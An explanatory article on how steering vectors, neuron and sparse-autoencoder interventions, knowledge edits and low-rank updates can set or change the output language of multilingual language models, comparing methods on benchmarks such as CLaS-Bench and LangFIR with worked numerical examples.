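# Steering vectors, knowledge editing and low-rank updates in multilingual language models

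## How a multilingual model handles language, and three ways to change it

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages to predict the next piece of a text. Most such models were trained on far more English than any other language, so they may answer a Hindi question in English, or answer it in Hindi and get it wrong. The usual remedies are a better prompt or more training, but researchers can also make a small change inside the model. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs, knowledge editing rewrites a small part of its weights so that it outputs a different fact, and a low-rank update is a compact correction trained on top of frozen weights. All three need access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open models, typically with about 1 to 14 billion parameters.

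Answering in the wrong language and answering incorrectly are separate failures. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen-3-32B on multiple-choice exam questions in six languages, including English. When the instructions and question were both in the target language, 51.8% of the answers were correct and 45.2% were in that language. When only the instructions were switched to English, accuracy rose to 60.5% and the share of answers in the question's language fell to 8.4%. An English reply to English instructions is arguably not an error, but 45.2% is low even for the first condition, where the instructions were in the target language. In that condition, the older Bloom-7.1B used the right language more often (68%) but was correct less often (16%). Improving a model's Hindi therefore involves at least two goals, and a change can help with one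 while hurting the other.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. This list is the token's first hidden state. Google's Gemma-3-4B uses 2,560 numbers per token and passes them through 34 layers.

A layer does not replace the hidden state; it computes an update and adds it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for intervening on model internals, write this as two additions, leaving out the normalisation steps:

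$$x' = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a vector added at layer 10 can affect every layer from 11 on.

Attention moves information between tokens, so the hidden state of the last word in a question can reflect the words before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately, in two steps. First, a matrix and a nonlinear function turn the hidden state into a longer list of activations, whose entries are called neurons. Then a second matrix, $W$, turns that list into an update for the residual stream. Researchers who edit a model's facts treat this second step as a lookup, in which the activations for "the Eiffel Tower" are a key and multiplying them by $W$ gives a value that helps the model produce "Paris". Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues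 (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, caution that this describes where editing methods write, which is not necessarily where the model stores the fact.

After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying the same matrix at an earlier layer, for example layer 15, shows which token the model would produce if it stopped there. This technique is called the logit lens, and it provided much of the early evidence about how multilingual models handle language.

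### Where language sits in the layers

*LangFIR* (2026) summarises the best-known logit-lens result, from Wendler and colleagues (2024). In Llama 2, the middle layers map text into a concept space close to English, and the later layers shift towards words of the target language. Tamo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen-3-32B. When they compared the hidden states of the same prompt in English and in five other languages, the similarity rose steeply in the early layers, stayed level through the middle and dropped in the last few. Training only those final layers, which hold 3 to 5% of the parameters, put over 98% of answers in the right language without a loss of accuracy.

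The closeness to English is not a necessary part of the picture. Bloom showed no English bias in the same test. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up anywhere from 90% to 20% of the text, and one more on French, German, Arabic and Chinese alone. They then broke the MLP computations down into sparse features and measured how evenly each feature fired across languages. Shared features peaked in the middle layers every time, including in the model with no English at all. (A 4-layer model did not show the pattern, so it seems to need some depth.)

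A layer can contain information that later layers never use, so these readings don't show what drives the output. Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested this in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They picked sentences that Gemma-3-4B translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the hidden state of the prompt's last token from the good translation run into the bad one, at one layer at a time, for 18 of the 34 layers. Copying before layer 15 had almost no effect. Around layer 16, it switched the output to English in 68 to 94% of cases, depending on the language pair, whether the copied state came from the same sentence or a random one. The source of the state began to matter at layer 17. On a reading-comprehension test, copying the state from the matching question gave an accuracy of 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer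 17, while copying from another question gave about 0.26 at both layers, close to chance for four options.

Outputs mostly switched to target languages other than English only at layers 22 to 24, and the effect was weak. At best, 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, and only 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 32 layers each, showed the same order at different depths. English came first, at layers 18 and 13 respectively, followed by content one layer later and the specific target language at layers 28 and 24.

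Qian and Scherrer call the first of these signals an English default. The copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so strictly the experiment shows that a request for English takes effect much earlier than a request for Swedish. That English is the default is a reasonable inference from this difference. Qian and Scherrer also changed only one token position at a time, so their map shows the information at that position, which is only part of what the model computes.

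What the first layers do is in dispute. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language steering, reports that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the vectors for different languages are most alike early on and furthest apart in layers 22 to 32, and concludes that early layers are language-neutral. Three other studies looked at one and the same model, Llama 3.2 1B, and arrived at three pictures:

- *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) places features that belong to one language in the middle-to-late layers, and features common to 9 to 15 languages in the early-to-middle ones. This agrees with *CLaS-Bench*.
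- Harrasse and colleagues found language-specific features at both ends and shared ones in between.
- Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, answer "everywhere". They trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the average hidden state of a sentence. It scored 0.91 at layer 1 (on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect) and never fell below 0.88.

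Since the model is the same, the disagreement probably comes from the measurements. A classifier needs only some trace of the language, which the tokens themselves provide. Thai, the only language in that data set written in Thai script, scores 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, stays around 0.76. A classifier can easily identify the language from a layer even if that layer mostly uses features that many languages share. Together, the results suggest that the language can be identified at every layer, that meaning is most widely shared across languages in the middle layers, and that the late layers have the most influence on the output language.

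In late layers too, language can be easy to read from the hidden state even where intervening has little effect on the output. Qian and Scherrer found that 50 sparse features capture over 90% of the direction separating Swedish from Norwegian Nynorsk around layer 24, but copying the entire hidden state there switched the output in only 6 or 7% of cases.

### Three interventions in one notation

Write $h$ for a token's hidden state at some layer, $W$ for a weight matrix and $x$ for the input to that matrix.

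Steering replaces the hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a fixed steering vector and the steering strength $\alpha$ sets how much of it to add. The model's weights don't change. A common method for computing $v$, DiffMean, takes the average hidden state over texts in the wanted language and subtracts the average over texts in another. In the experiment on Gemma-3-4B, steering with the average difference between good and bad runs switched the output to English about as well as copying a complete hidden state did.

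The two weight changes need the notion of rank, which is the number of independent directions a matrix uses. A rank-one matrix is a column times a row, $rk^\top$, and whatever input it receives, its output is some multiple of $r$. A rank-one edit replaces $W$ with $W + rk^\top$, so that

$$(W + rk^\top)x = Wx + (k \cdot x)\,r$$

The dot product $k \cdot x$ measures how much the input $x$ overlaps with $k$. In an editing method such as ROME, $k$ matches the key of one fact and $r$ is the change that produces the new answer.

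LoRA (low-rank adaptation) replaces $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ has a few columns and $A$ has the same number of rows. The product $BA$ is a sum of rank-one matrices, $b_1a_1^\top + b_2a_2^\top + \dots$, so with a single term it has the same form as the edit above. LoRA learns $B$ and $A$ from many training examples, while an edit is built around particular facts. A rank-8 update to a $4096 \times 4096$ matrix needs 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million entries.

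A two-dimensional example shows the most important difference. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that the unmodified model returns its input. Set $v = r = (0, 2)$, $\alpha = 1$ and $k = (1, 0)$. Here $(1, 0)$ stands for the key for a fact in English, $(0.6, 0.8)$ for its key in a related language, and $(0, 1)$ for its key in a distant one. In a real model, the steering vector goes into the residual stream and $W$ sits inside an MLP, but in this example both act at the same place to make them comparable.

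| Input | Overlap with $k$ | After steering | After the rank-one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 2.8) | (0.6, 2) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) |

Steering adds 2 to the second coordinate of every input. The edit adds 2 in English, 1.2 in the related language and nothing in the distant one, and it pushes the last input the opposite way. A LoRA update has more room. Give it a second piece with $a_2 = (0, 1)$ and $b_2 = (1, 0)$, and the distant-language input moves to $(1, 1)$ while the English one stays at $(1, 2)$. (In two dimensions, rank two is already the maximum. In a real model, rank 8 is a tiny part of what is possible.)

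A steering vector shifts every input equally only at the point where it is added. The later layers are nonlinear, so the same shift can turn one answer into fluent Spanish and another into nonsense. Steering is the easiest of the three methods to undo. As Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Activations*, an operator can switch a steering vector on or off, or change its strength, between requests. An operator can also remove a LoRA update as long as it stays separate from the frozen weights, and can reverse a rank-one edit if someone kept $r$ and $k$.

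### Side effects, and changes that reach too few or too many languages

A side effect is any change in a language, fact or ability that the intervention was not meant to change. Five kinds come up repeatedly:

- The model answers in the wrong language, or mixes two. An intervention aimed at accuracy or safety can cause this as easily as one aimed at language.
- Accuracy or coherence drops while the language is right. *CLaS-Bench* found that strong steering in early layers severely damages the coherence of the text.
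- Other languages get worse. A test in the target language alone will miss this.
- Unrelated facts change. An edit acts on every input that overlaps with $k$, and neighbouring facts often have similar keys.
- Safety behaviour changes, for instance when the model stops refusing harmful requests. Ostermann and colleagues warn that steering could circumvent or conflict with what a model acquired in safety training, and that researchers do not yet understand these interactions well.

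The overlap term also explains much of why an edit reaches too few languages. Verma and colleagues measured how much keys in other languages overlap with the English key in Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where the English key scores 1 with itself and directions common to many keys count for less. The overlap for German peaks at about 0.4, near layer 12, while for Hindi and Urdu it stays below 0.08 at every layer. An edit that writes the full change $r$ in English therefore writes at most about 40% of it in German and less than 8% in Hindi. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the middle layers hold facts in a fully language-neutral form, because the same question would then produce the same key in English and Hindi, and an edit made in English would carry over. They fit better with Martins and Dunn's finding that sentences group by language even in the middle of the network, whatever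 they are about.

A change can also have the opposite problem of reaching too many languages. Steering is the obvious case, because a steering vector has no $k$ to restrict it and shifts every token the operator applies it to, whatever the language of the request. The vector's direction may also be less specific than its label. In *CLaS-Bench*, the vectors for languages within the Romance, Germanic and Slavic families resemble others in the same family, so steering towards Spanish probably also steers partly towards Portuguese.

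Languages also share parts of the network. Martins and Dunn cite earlier work in which about 25% of the neurons active on Japanese tasks were also active on Chinese ones, and switching off one language's neurons hurt performance in the other. Training on one language can also affect a distant one. When Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned one of their small models on German, features for Arabic were among those that changed most.

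## Building a steering vector that sets the output language

DiffMean is the natural method to try first when an operator wants a model to answer in a particular language, such as Spanish, because it needs no training and very little text.

1. Collect text in Spanish, the target language, and in a source language such as English. *LangFIR* used 100 pairs of translated sentences, while *CLaS-Bench* used 10 million tokens of web text per language.
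2. Run both sets through the model and record the hidden states at one layer.
3. Average the Spanish hidden states, average the English ones, and subtract the English average from the Spanish one.
4. Divide the difference by its own length, which gives a vector of length 1.
5. Do the same at several layers and try a few strengths at each, on prompts that the final test does not use. Keep the best combination of layer and strength.
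6. While the model generates its answer, multiply the vector by the chosen strength and add it to the hidden state at that layer. *LangFIR* adds it only to the newest token at each step.

In symbols, with $T$ for the target language and $S$ for the source:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{\bar h_T - \bar h_S}{\lVert \bar h_T - \bar h_S \rVert}$$

For a small example, imagine hidden states of only three numbers, and two sentences that exist in both languages.

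| Sentence about | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| the weather | (4, 1, 0) | (5, 3, 1) |
| trains | (0, 3, 2) | (1, 5, 5) |
| *Average* | (2, 2, 1) | (3, 4, 3) |

The difference between the averages is $(1, 2, 2)$. Its length is $\sqrt{1+4+4} = 3$, so the normalised vector is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$. At strength 3, steering moves a hidden state by the distance between the two languages' averages. At strength 6, it moves the state twice as far, so the hidden state of a new English request goes from $(3, 0, 1)$ to $(5, 4, 5)$.

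### Why subtraction removes the content

In the example, changing the topic moves a hidden state further than changing the language does. Yet the topic has no effect on the steering vector, because both languages have the same two topics and the subtraction cancels them. What remains is whatever differs between Spanish and English on average. (The weather sentences differ by $(1, 2, 1)$ and the train sentences by $(1, 2, 3)$, and averaging evens this out.)

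More generally, suppose that a hidden state is roughly a content part $c$ plus a language part $\ell$ plus noise. Then, apart from the noise,

$$\bar h_T - \bar h_S = (\ell_T - \ell_S) + (\bar c_T - \bar c_S)$$

Parallel texts, which are translations of each other, make the last bracket close to zero. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), a method for correcting answers in the wrong language, starts from the hypothesis that the hidden states of parallel texts differ mainly because of how the model encodes the language.

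Without parallel text, the vector can also capture differences in topic. If both Spanish sentences in the example were about trains and both had the hidden state $(1, 5, 5)$, the difference would be $(-1, 3, 4)$. That vector still points mostly towards Spanish (its cosine similarity with the correct one is 0.85, where 1 means the same direction), but it also points towards trains. Collecting more text reduces the noise but doesn't remove a consistent difference in topics. If Spanish web pages discuss football more often than English ones, a vector computed from 10 million tokens will still include that difference.

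It is unclear how much this matters in practice. DiffMean worked reasonably well with both *LangFIR*'s 100 translated pairs and the web text in *CLaS-Bench*, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much this matters. Splitting a hidden state into content plus language is also only an approximation. Verma and colleagues measured a small overlap between English and Hindi fact keys, which suggests that the two parts interact.

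Researchers also differ in what they subtract. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) subtracts the average over all other languages from the target's average. *ReCoVeR* averages the means of all languages, including the target, treats the result as the shared content $c$, and subtracts that. If every language contributes equally, these are the same vector up to its length. With $n$ languages, and $\bar h_{\text{rest}}$ for the average over the other $n-1$,

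$$\bar h_T - \bar h_{\text{rest}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(\bar h_T - c)$$

After normalisation there is no difference. Subtracting a single source language does give a different vector, because it also pushes the hidden state away from that language. Subtracting English is probably useful for an English request but makes less sense for a Korean one.

### How CLaS-Bench compares the methods

*CLaS-Bench* (January 2026) is the broadest comparison of ways to set the output language. It has 70 open-ended prompts, such as explaining quantum computing or introducing oneself as a medieval knight at a banquet. Google Translate produced versions in 31 other languages, and native speakers corrected them. For each target language, the model receives all 70 prompts in all 32 languages and should always answer in the target language. That makes 2,240 answers per target language and 71,680 per method.

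Two scores measure the result. Forcing is the share of answers in the target language, according to the language identifier fastText. Relevance comes from another model, Qwen-3-8B, which gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for being a coherent reply to the question, with instructions to ignore the language it is in. (The benchmark rescales the average to run from 0 to 1.) The steering score is the harmonic mean of forcing $F$ and relevance $R$:

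$$\text{score} = \frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

With forcing of 0.98 and relevance of 0.80, the harmonic mean is $1.568 / 1.78 = 0.88$, almost the same as the ordinary average of 0.89. The two differ much more when one score is very low. A method that does nothing leaves each answer in the language of its question, so about 1 in 32 answers is in the target language anyway, which gives a forcing score of 0.03. If relevance is 0.95, the ordinary average is 0.49, but the harmonic mean is 0.06. A score near 6 out of 100 means that the method had no effect, and many entries in the per-language results are close to 6.

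The score combines two averages, so it doesn't measure whether the same answers pass both tests. If half the answers are in Spanish and half are relevant, the score is 0.50 even if no relevant answer is in Spanish.

The benchmark compares eight methods:

- **DiffMean** is the procedure above.
- **Neuron steering** raises the activations of neurons that fire mostly for the target language, and can also switch off those of other languages.
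- **Prompting** adds an instruction after the question. One version is in English ("Respond in German") and the other in the target language ("Antworte auf Deutsch").
- **Probe** vectors come from a linear classifier that learns to tell the target language's hidden states from those of other languages. The classifier's weights serve as the steering vector.
- **SAE** steering applies DiffMean to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands, and then converts the result back.
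- **LDA** (linear discriminant analysis) takes the difference between the target's mean and that of other languages, and gives more weight to directions in which hidden states vary little within a language.
- **PCA** (principal component analysis) finds the 20 directions in which the target language's hidden states vary most. It takes the part of the current hidden state that lies in those directions, scales it to length 1 and adds it at the chosen strength.

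The table gives the averages over all 32 target languages, as percentages. The last column is for Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built to be multilingual.

| Method | Forcing, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Relevance, Llama | Score, Llama | Score, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Prompt in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Prompt in target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 88.9 |
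| Probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| SAE | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 | not tested |
| LDA | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| PCA | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 7.1 |

### Why the more sophisticated vectors do worse

PCA has the lowest score on both models, which is unsurprising because it uses text in only one language and subtracts the mean of that text before looking for directions. For Spanish text, this removes what all the hidden states have in common, which is the language itself, and that is what DiffMean keeps. In the three-number example, the Spanish states minus their mean are $(2, -1, -2)$ and $(-2, 1, 2)$, and the only direction left runs between trains and the weather. On Llama, the relevance of 8.9% shows that PCA steering mostly ruined the text. The forcing of 48.6% is weak evidence that the steering worked, since fastText assigns a language even to gibberish.

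Probes and LDA fail differently, in that their relevance stays high on Llama but they mostly leave the answer in the language of the question. Both look for the direction that best tells languages apart, and pushing along that direction need not change the output language. In the earlier example, the difference was $(1, 2, 2)$. If the three numbers in the hidden states have variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 within a language and are uncorrelated, LDA divides each entry of the difference by its variance, which gives $(0.25, 2, 8)$, or $(0.03, 0.24, 0.97)$ after normalisation. This is a good direction for a classifier because the third number is the most reliable sign of Spanish. But adding it to a hidden state barely changes the first number, which later layers may well depend on.

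*CLaS-Bench* suggests that methods trained to separate languages overfit to features of their training data. It also used different amounts of text for different methods, from 10 million tokens per language for DiffMean and neurons down to 100,000 for LDA, and acknowledges that this may affect the comparison.

The poor result for LDA does not hold everywhere. *LangFIR* gave all its methods the same 100 sentences per language and tuned each method separately. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, LDA slightly outperformed DiffMean on a translation task (22.7 against 22.2), but on Gemma 3 1B it scored far lower (2.0 against 15.3). The good Llama result may be due to smoothing. A hundred sentences are too few to estimate how thousands of activation values vary together, so implementations of LDA often smooth the estimate, which pulls the vector towards DiffMean.

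The SAE score of 42.3 also needs some care because sparse autoencoders for this Llama model existed for only five layers, so *CLaS-Bench* could not search as widely as it did for DiffMean. The paper reports in its text that SAE steering works best at layer 25 with strength 15, but it lists strength 5 in its final settings. If the reported score comes from strength 5, it understates the method. In *LangFIR*, the same kind of vector came close to DiffMean on both Gemma models and fell far behind only on Llama (4.7 against 22.2), so the autoencoder's quality probably matters a lot.

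### Does steering beat prompting?

On Llama, DiffMean has the highest average score, and it has the highest score outright in 19 of the 32 languages. The claim in the *CLaS-Bench* abstract that DiffMean "consistently outperforms all other methods" is therefore true of the average but not of every language. The sentence is still in the version published in July 2026. Neuron steering scores higher than DiffMean in eight languages, including German, Hindi and English, though by under three points in six of them. At least one of the two prompts scores higher than DiffMean in six languages, mostly by a wide margin. The table shows those six, with English and Korean for comparison.

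| Target language | Prompt in English | Prompt in target language | DiffMean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 33.5 | 38.2 | 8.5 |
| Maltese | 68.7 | 64.5 | 15.6 |
| Georgian | 80.3 | 67.9 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 83.8 | 79.6 | 49.8 |
| Kazakh | 63.7 | 56.6 | 42.1 |
| Slovak | 83.5 | 52.9 | 77.7 |
| *Korean* | 42.7 | 66.4 | 89.8 |
| *English* | 7.1 | 7.1 | 95.9 |

Apart from Slovak, where the margin is small, these languages have relatively little text online. *CLaS-Bench* rates each language's resources from 1 to 5, and Tibetan, Maltese, Georgian and Swahili are four of the five languages rated 1 or 2. The fifth is Norwegian, where DiffMean does well, perhaps because the model can draw on Danish and Swedish. An inability to write these languages doesn't fully explain the steering failure. Llama answered in Maltese 95% of the time when given an English instruction, compared with 9% with DiffMean.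 The instructed answers received 54% of the possible relevance points.

On Llama, the English instruction worked in over 90% of cases for Swahili, Maltese and Georgian, but in only 44% for Chinese and 28% for Korean. This contradicts part of the paper's interpretation, that models ignore explicit language instructions particularly in lower-resource languages.

The instruction "Respond in English" had practically no effect. Only 3.7% of answers were in English after it, and about 3.1% of the questions were in English to begin with. The benchmark doesn't explain why, although Llama is best at English and follows the same instruction for Maltese. It tested only one wording, placed after the question, and a different wording or a system prompt might well work better. DiffMean would still lead if English were left out, since that raises the average for the English prompt only from 67.7 to about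 69.

The ranking reverses on Aya, where both prompts score higher than DiffMean on average. DiffMean beats them in only two languages, English and Tibetan, and its Tibetan score is just 16.7. Aya follows the instructions more reliably than Llama does, with the English prompt producing the right language in 94.7% of cases, against 54.8% on Llama. So the headline result depends heavily on Llama's poor response to one style of prompt. *CLaS-Bench* also notes that prompting generally did better than the other methods on an English benchmark for steering towards concepts.

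*CLaS-Bench* reports every steering method at the best layer and strength from its own sweep. It mentions no separate questions for that sweep, so the settings were apparently chosen on the test questions. This favours steering over prompting, since the prompts had nothing to tune. The advantage is probably small for DiffMean, because all 32 languages share the same two settings (layer 20 and strength 5). It seems unlikely to account for the whole 17-point lead on Llama.

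*LangFIR* avoids the problem by using different sentences to build the vectors, tune them and test them. Its results are mixed as well. On translation from English into twelve languages, it multiplied the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Prompting averaged 30.8 over three models and DiffMean 20.5. On a second task, the models read an English passage and had to answer a question about it in one of five other languages. There, DiffMean scored 18.9 and prompting 10.8, on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Prompting did worse than giving no language instruction at all (13.2), because the models nearly always replied in English. (An English reply can still score points, since many names and numbers are the same across languages.)

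*LangFIR* suggests that the long English passage may bias the models towards English in a way that an instruction does not reliably overcome. That is plausible, but the three models had no instruction training, and such models often ignore instructions. Most people use instruction-tuned models, for which Aya's 94.7% is at least as relevant.

It therefore makes sense for an operator to try a plain instruction first and build a vector if the instruction fails. The case for an instruction is even stronger for languages with little training text, at least on these two models. An instruction and a vector can also be used together, but none of the eight methods in *CLaS-Bench* combines them.

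### Choosing the layer and the strength

The right strength depends on the layer, so tuning one with the other fixed can miss the best setting. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *CLaS-Bench* found that a strength of 1 was enough for scores above 80 in the early layers, but the best result came from around layer 20 of 32 and needed a strength of 5. Strong steering made the output less coherent when applied in early layers, but not in late ones.

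*CLaS-Bench* takes this as a sign that later layers store language more separately from everything else. Part of it may have a simpler explanation. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so hidden states tend to grow longer with depth, while the normalised steering vector always has length 1. If a hidden state has length 5 at an early layer and 50 at a late one, adding a perpendicular steering vector scaled to length 5 turns the early state by 45 degrees and the late one by less than 6. An early change also passes through more layers, each of which can amplify it.

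For the same reason, a strength that works on one model can be useless on another. These are the DiffMean settings that *LangFIR* selected on its tuning sentences:

| Model | Layer | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 or 21, depending on the data set | 10 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17 | 1,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23 | 10,000 |

The thousandfold gap in strength between Llama and the larger Gemma is most likely because Gemma's hidden states have much larger norms. Dividing the strength by the typical hidden-state norm at the chosen layer would make the values easier to compare, but neither paper does this.

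The chosen layers all lie between about halfway and two thirds of the way through the model, which agrees with layer 20 in *CLaS-Bench*. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because *LangFIR* only tried layers from 40% of the depth onwards. On Llama, the chosen strength of 10 was also the highest that *LangFIR* tried, so the best strength may be higher. For the Gemma models, it increased the strength tenfold at each step, so it may have missed a better value in between.

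Aya doesn't fit the pattern, because its best DiffMean setting in *CLaS-Bench* was early and strong (layer 4, strength 10), and its answers still received 92% of the possible relevance points. Steering late is therefore a reasonable first guess for Llama and Gemma, but a new model needs its own sweep.

A sweep also needs to measure both language and quality. The share of answers in the right language can keep rising with strength after the text has begun to deteriorate, so someone who looks only at that share will tend to choose too high a value. A setting that is best on average may be poor for particular languages, so an operator who needs only one language, such as Swahili, is better off tuning on that language. *LangFIR* tuned its settings on Chinese, Spanish, French and German and applied them to all twelve of its languages, and it gives this as one possible reason for weaker results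 in some of them.

### Vectors for related languages

*Multilingual Steering by Design* and *CLaS-Bench* both find that vectors for languages of the same family resemble one another. In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, this resemblance appears at the layers selected for steering, where the vectors for all families also share a common component.

Part of any such similarity can come from the subtraction. Suppose three languages are equally far from one another, and one serves as the source for the other two. The two vectors are then two sides of an equilateral triangle, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 even if the languages are unrelated. Subtracting the average over all languages mostly removes this effect. With 32 equally distant languages, the similarity between any two vectors would be about −0.03. The family groups are therefore more convincing in *Multilingual Steering by Design*,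 which compares each language with all the others.

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) adds behavioural evidence. It used vectors from English to a target language to improve accuracy on tasks where the prompt contains worked examples. It covered 19 languages and three models, and found that a vector built for one language also helped with related ones. This could be useful for languages with too little text to build a good vector.

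The same closeness makes it harder to steer a model to one particular language within a family. On Aya, DiffMean produced the right language in 97% of answers for Czech but only 61% for Slovak, and in 95% for Swedish but about 70% for Danish and Norwegian. With an English instruction, the same model reached 85% for Slovak and over 99% for Danish and Norwegian, so fastText can evidently tell these languages apart. The scores don't record which language the other answers were in, but the model probably slipped into a closely related one. In one sample answer, steering from French to Slovak produced the Czech phrase "hudební zážitek" (musical experience) instead of the Slovak "hudobný zážitok".

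## Steering with single neurons or sparse-autoencoder features

A DiffMean vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 unlabeled entries, so it is hard to tell which reflect Spanish and which reflect a difference in topic. A single neuron or SAE feature is easier to inspect because researchers can look up which texts activate it. If only Spanish text does, changing that neuron or feature should do less damage to the model's other behavior.

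Steering with a single neuron or SAE feature still mostly amounts to adding a vector. In the second step of a simple MLP, each neuron's activation multiplies one column of the matrix $W$, so raising the activation by $b$ adds $b$ times that column to the residual stream. Each SAE feature also has its own direction. The main difference from DiffMean is therefore how researchers pick the direction. Switching a neuron off is a partial exception, because it only affects the tokens on which the neuron was active.

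### Finding language neurons with LAPE

*Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE), the most common method for finding such neurons. LAPE counts a neuron as active on a token if its activation is above zero.

1. Run text in several languages through the model, one language at a time. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language.
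2. For each neuron, compute the share of tokens on which it is active in each language, $p_k$.
3. Divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Call the results $q_k$.
4. Compute the entropy, $-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$. It is low if one language dominates and high if the neuron is equally active in all of them.
5. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, but only those with at least one $p_k$ above a threshold. For Llama 2 70B, the threshold was 0.515.
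6. Assign each remaining neuron to every language in which it exceeds the threshold.

Here are four invented neurons, with the share of tokens on which each is active:

| Neuron | Spanish | Portuguese | Hindi | Chinese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.39 |
| C | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

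For neuron A, the normalised shares are 0.95 for Spanish and about 0.017 for each of the others, so the entropy is $-0.95\ln 0.95 - 3(0.017\ln 0.017) \approx 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25$. Neuron B has the maximum entropy for four languages, $\ln 4 = 1.39$. Neuron D has the lowest entropy, but the threshold removes it because it is hardly ever active. Neuron C may well be among the lowest 1%, in which case LAPE assigns it to both Spanish and Portuguese. A "Spanish neuron" in this literature need not be exclusive to Spanish. The result also depends heavily on the two cut-offs, as *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns.

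In Llama 2 70B, LAPE assigned about 5,000 to 6,000 neurons to each of six languages but only 836 to English. Tang and colleagues suggest that a dominant language needs fewer neurons. Alternatively, the model may also use its English neurons for other languages, which would give them a high entropy and keep LAPE from selecting them.

### Switching neurons off and on

Tang and colleagues first used these neurons to get Llama 2 70B to answer in the language of the question, by raising the neurons for that language to their average activation in it. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian, from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese and from 73% to 90% for French. GPT-4 also rated the content higher in five of six languages. They showed only one example of switching languages, in which they turned Spanish neurons off and Chinese neurons on for a Spanish question about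 time management. The answer is in Chinese, apart from its first word, "Time".

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, tested the switch on a larger scale. They set the source language's neurons to zero (or slightly below) and added to each target neuron its average activation $b_i$ in the target language:

$$a_i \leftarrow 0 \;\text{ (source)}, \qquad a_i \leftarrow a_i + b_i \;\text{ (target)}$$

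Earlier work replaced $a_i$ with the average rather than adding the average to it. If a neuron's average is 1.2 and its activation on the current token is 0.3, addition gives 1.5 and preserves the differences between tokens, whereas replacement gives 1.2 for every token.

The test consisted of six short questions, such as "How are you today?", in 21 languages. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had to answer each in a different language. These are the percentages of success with the top 5% of neurons:

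| Method | Target on | Source off, target on |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 43.3 | 55.4 |
| Replacement | 32.8 | 42.8 |
| DiffMean | 37.5 | 51.2 |

Turning off the source language helped with every method. The DiffMean result changes with the share of neurons selected, so this version apparently shifts only those neurons rather than the whole hidden state. The table therefore doesn't contradict *CLaS-Bench*, where ordinary DiffMean did slightly better than neurons on Llama and slightly worse on Aya. Success here means only that fastText recognised the target language, and Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that answer quality needs more testing, especially in low-resource languages.

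### How a sparse autoencoder isolates a language

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which limits how cleanly it can control a language. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these. An SAE computes its feature activations $f$ from a hidden state $h$, and an approximation $\hat h$ from the features:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

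ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training pushes $\hat h$ toward $h$ while keeping most features at zero. For Gemma-2-9B, one public SAE turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features. Each feature $j$ has a direction in the residual stream, $d_j$, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

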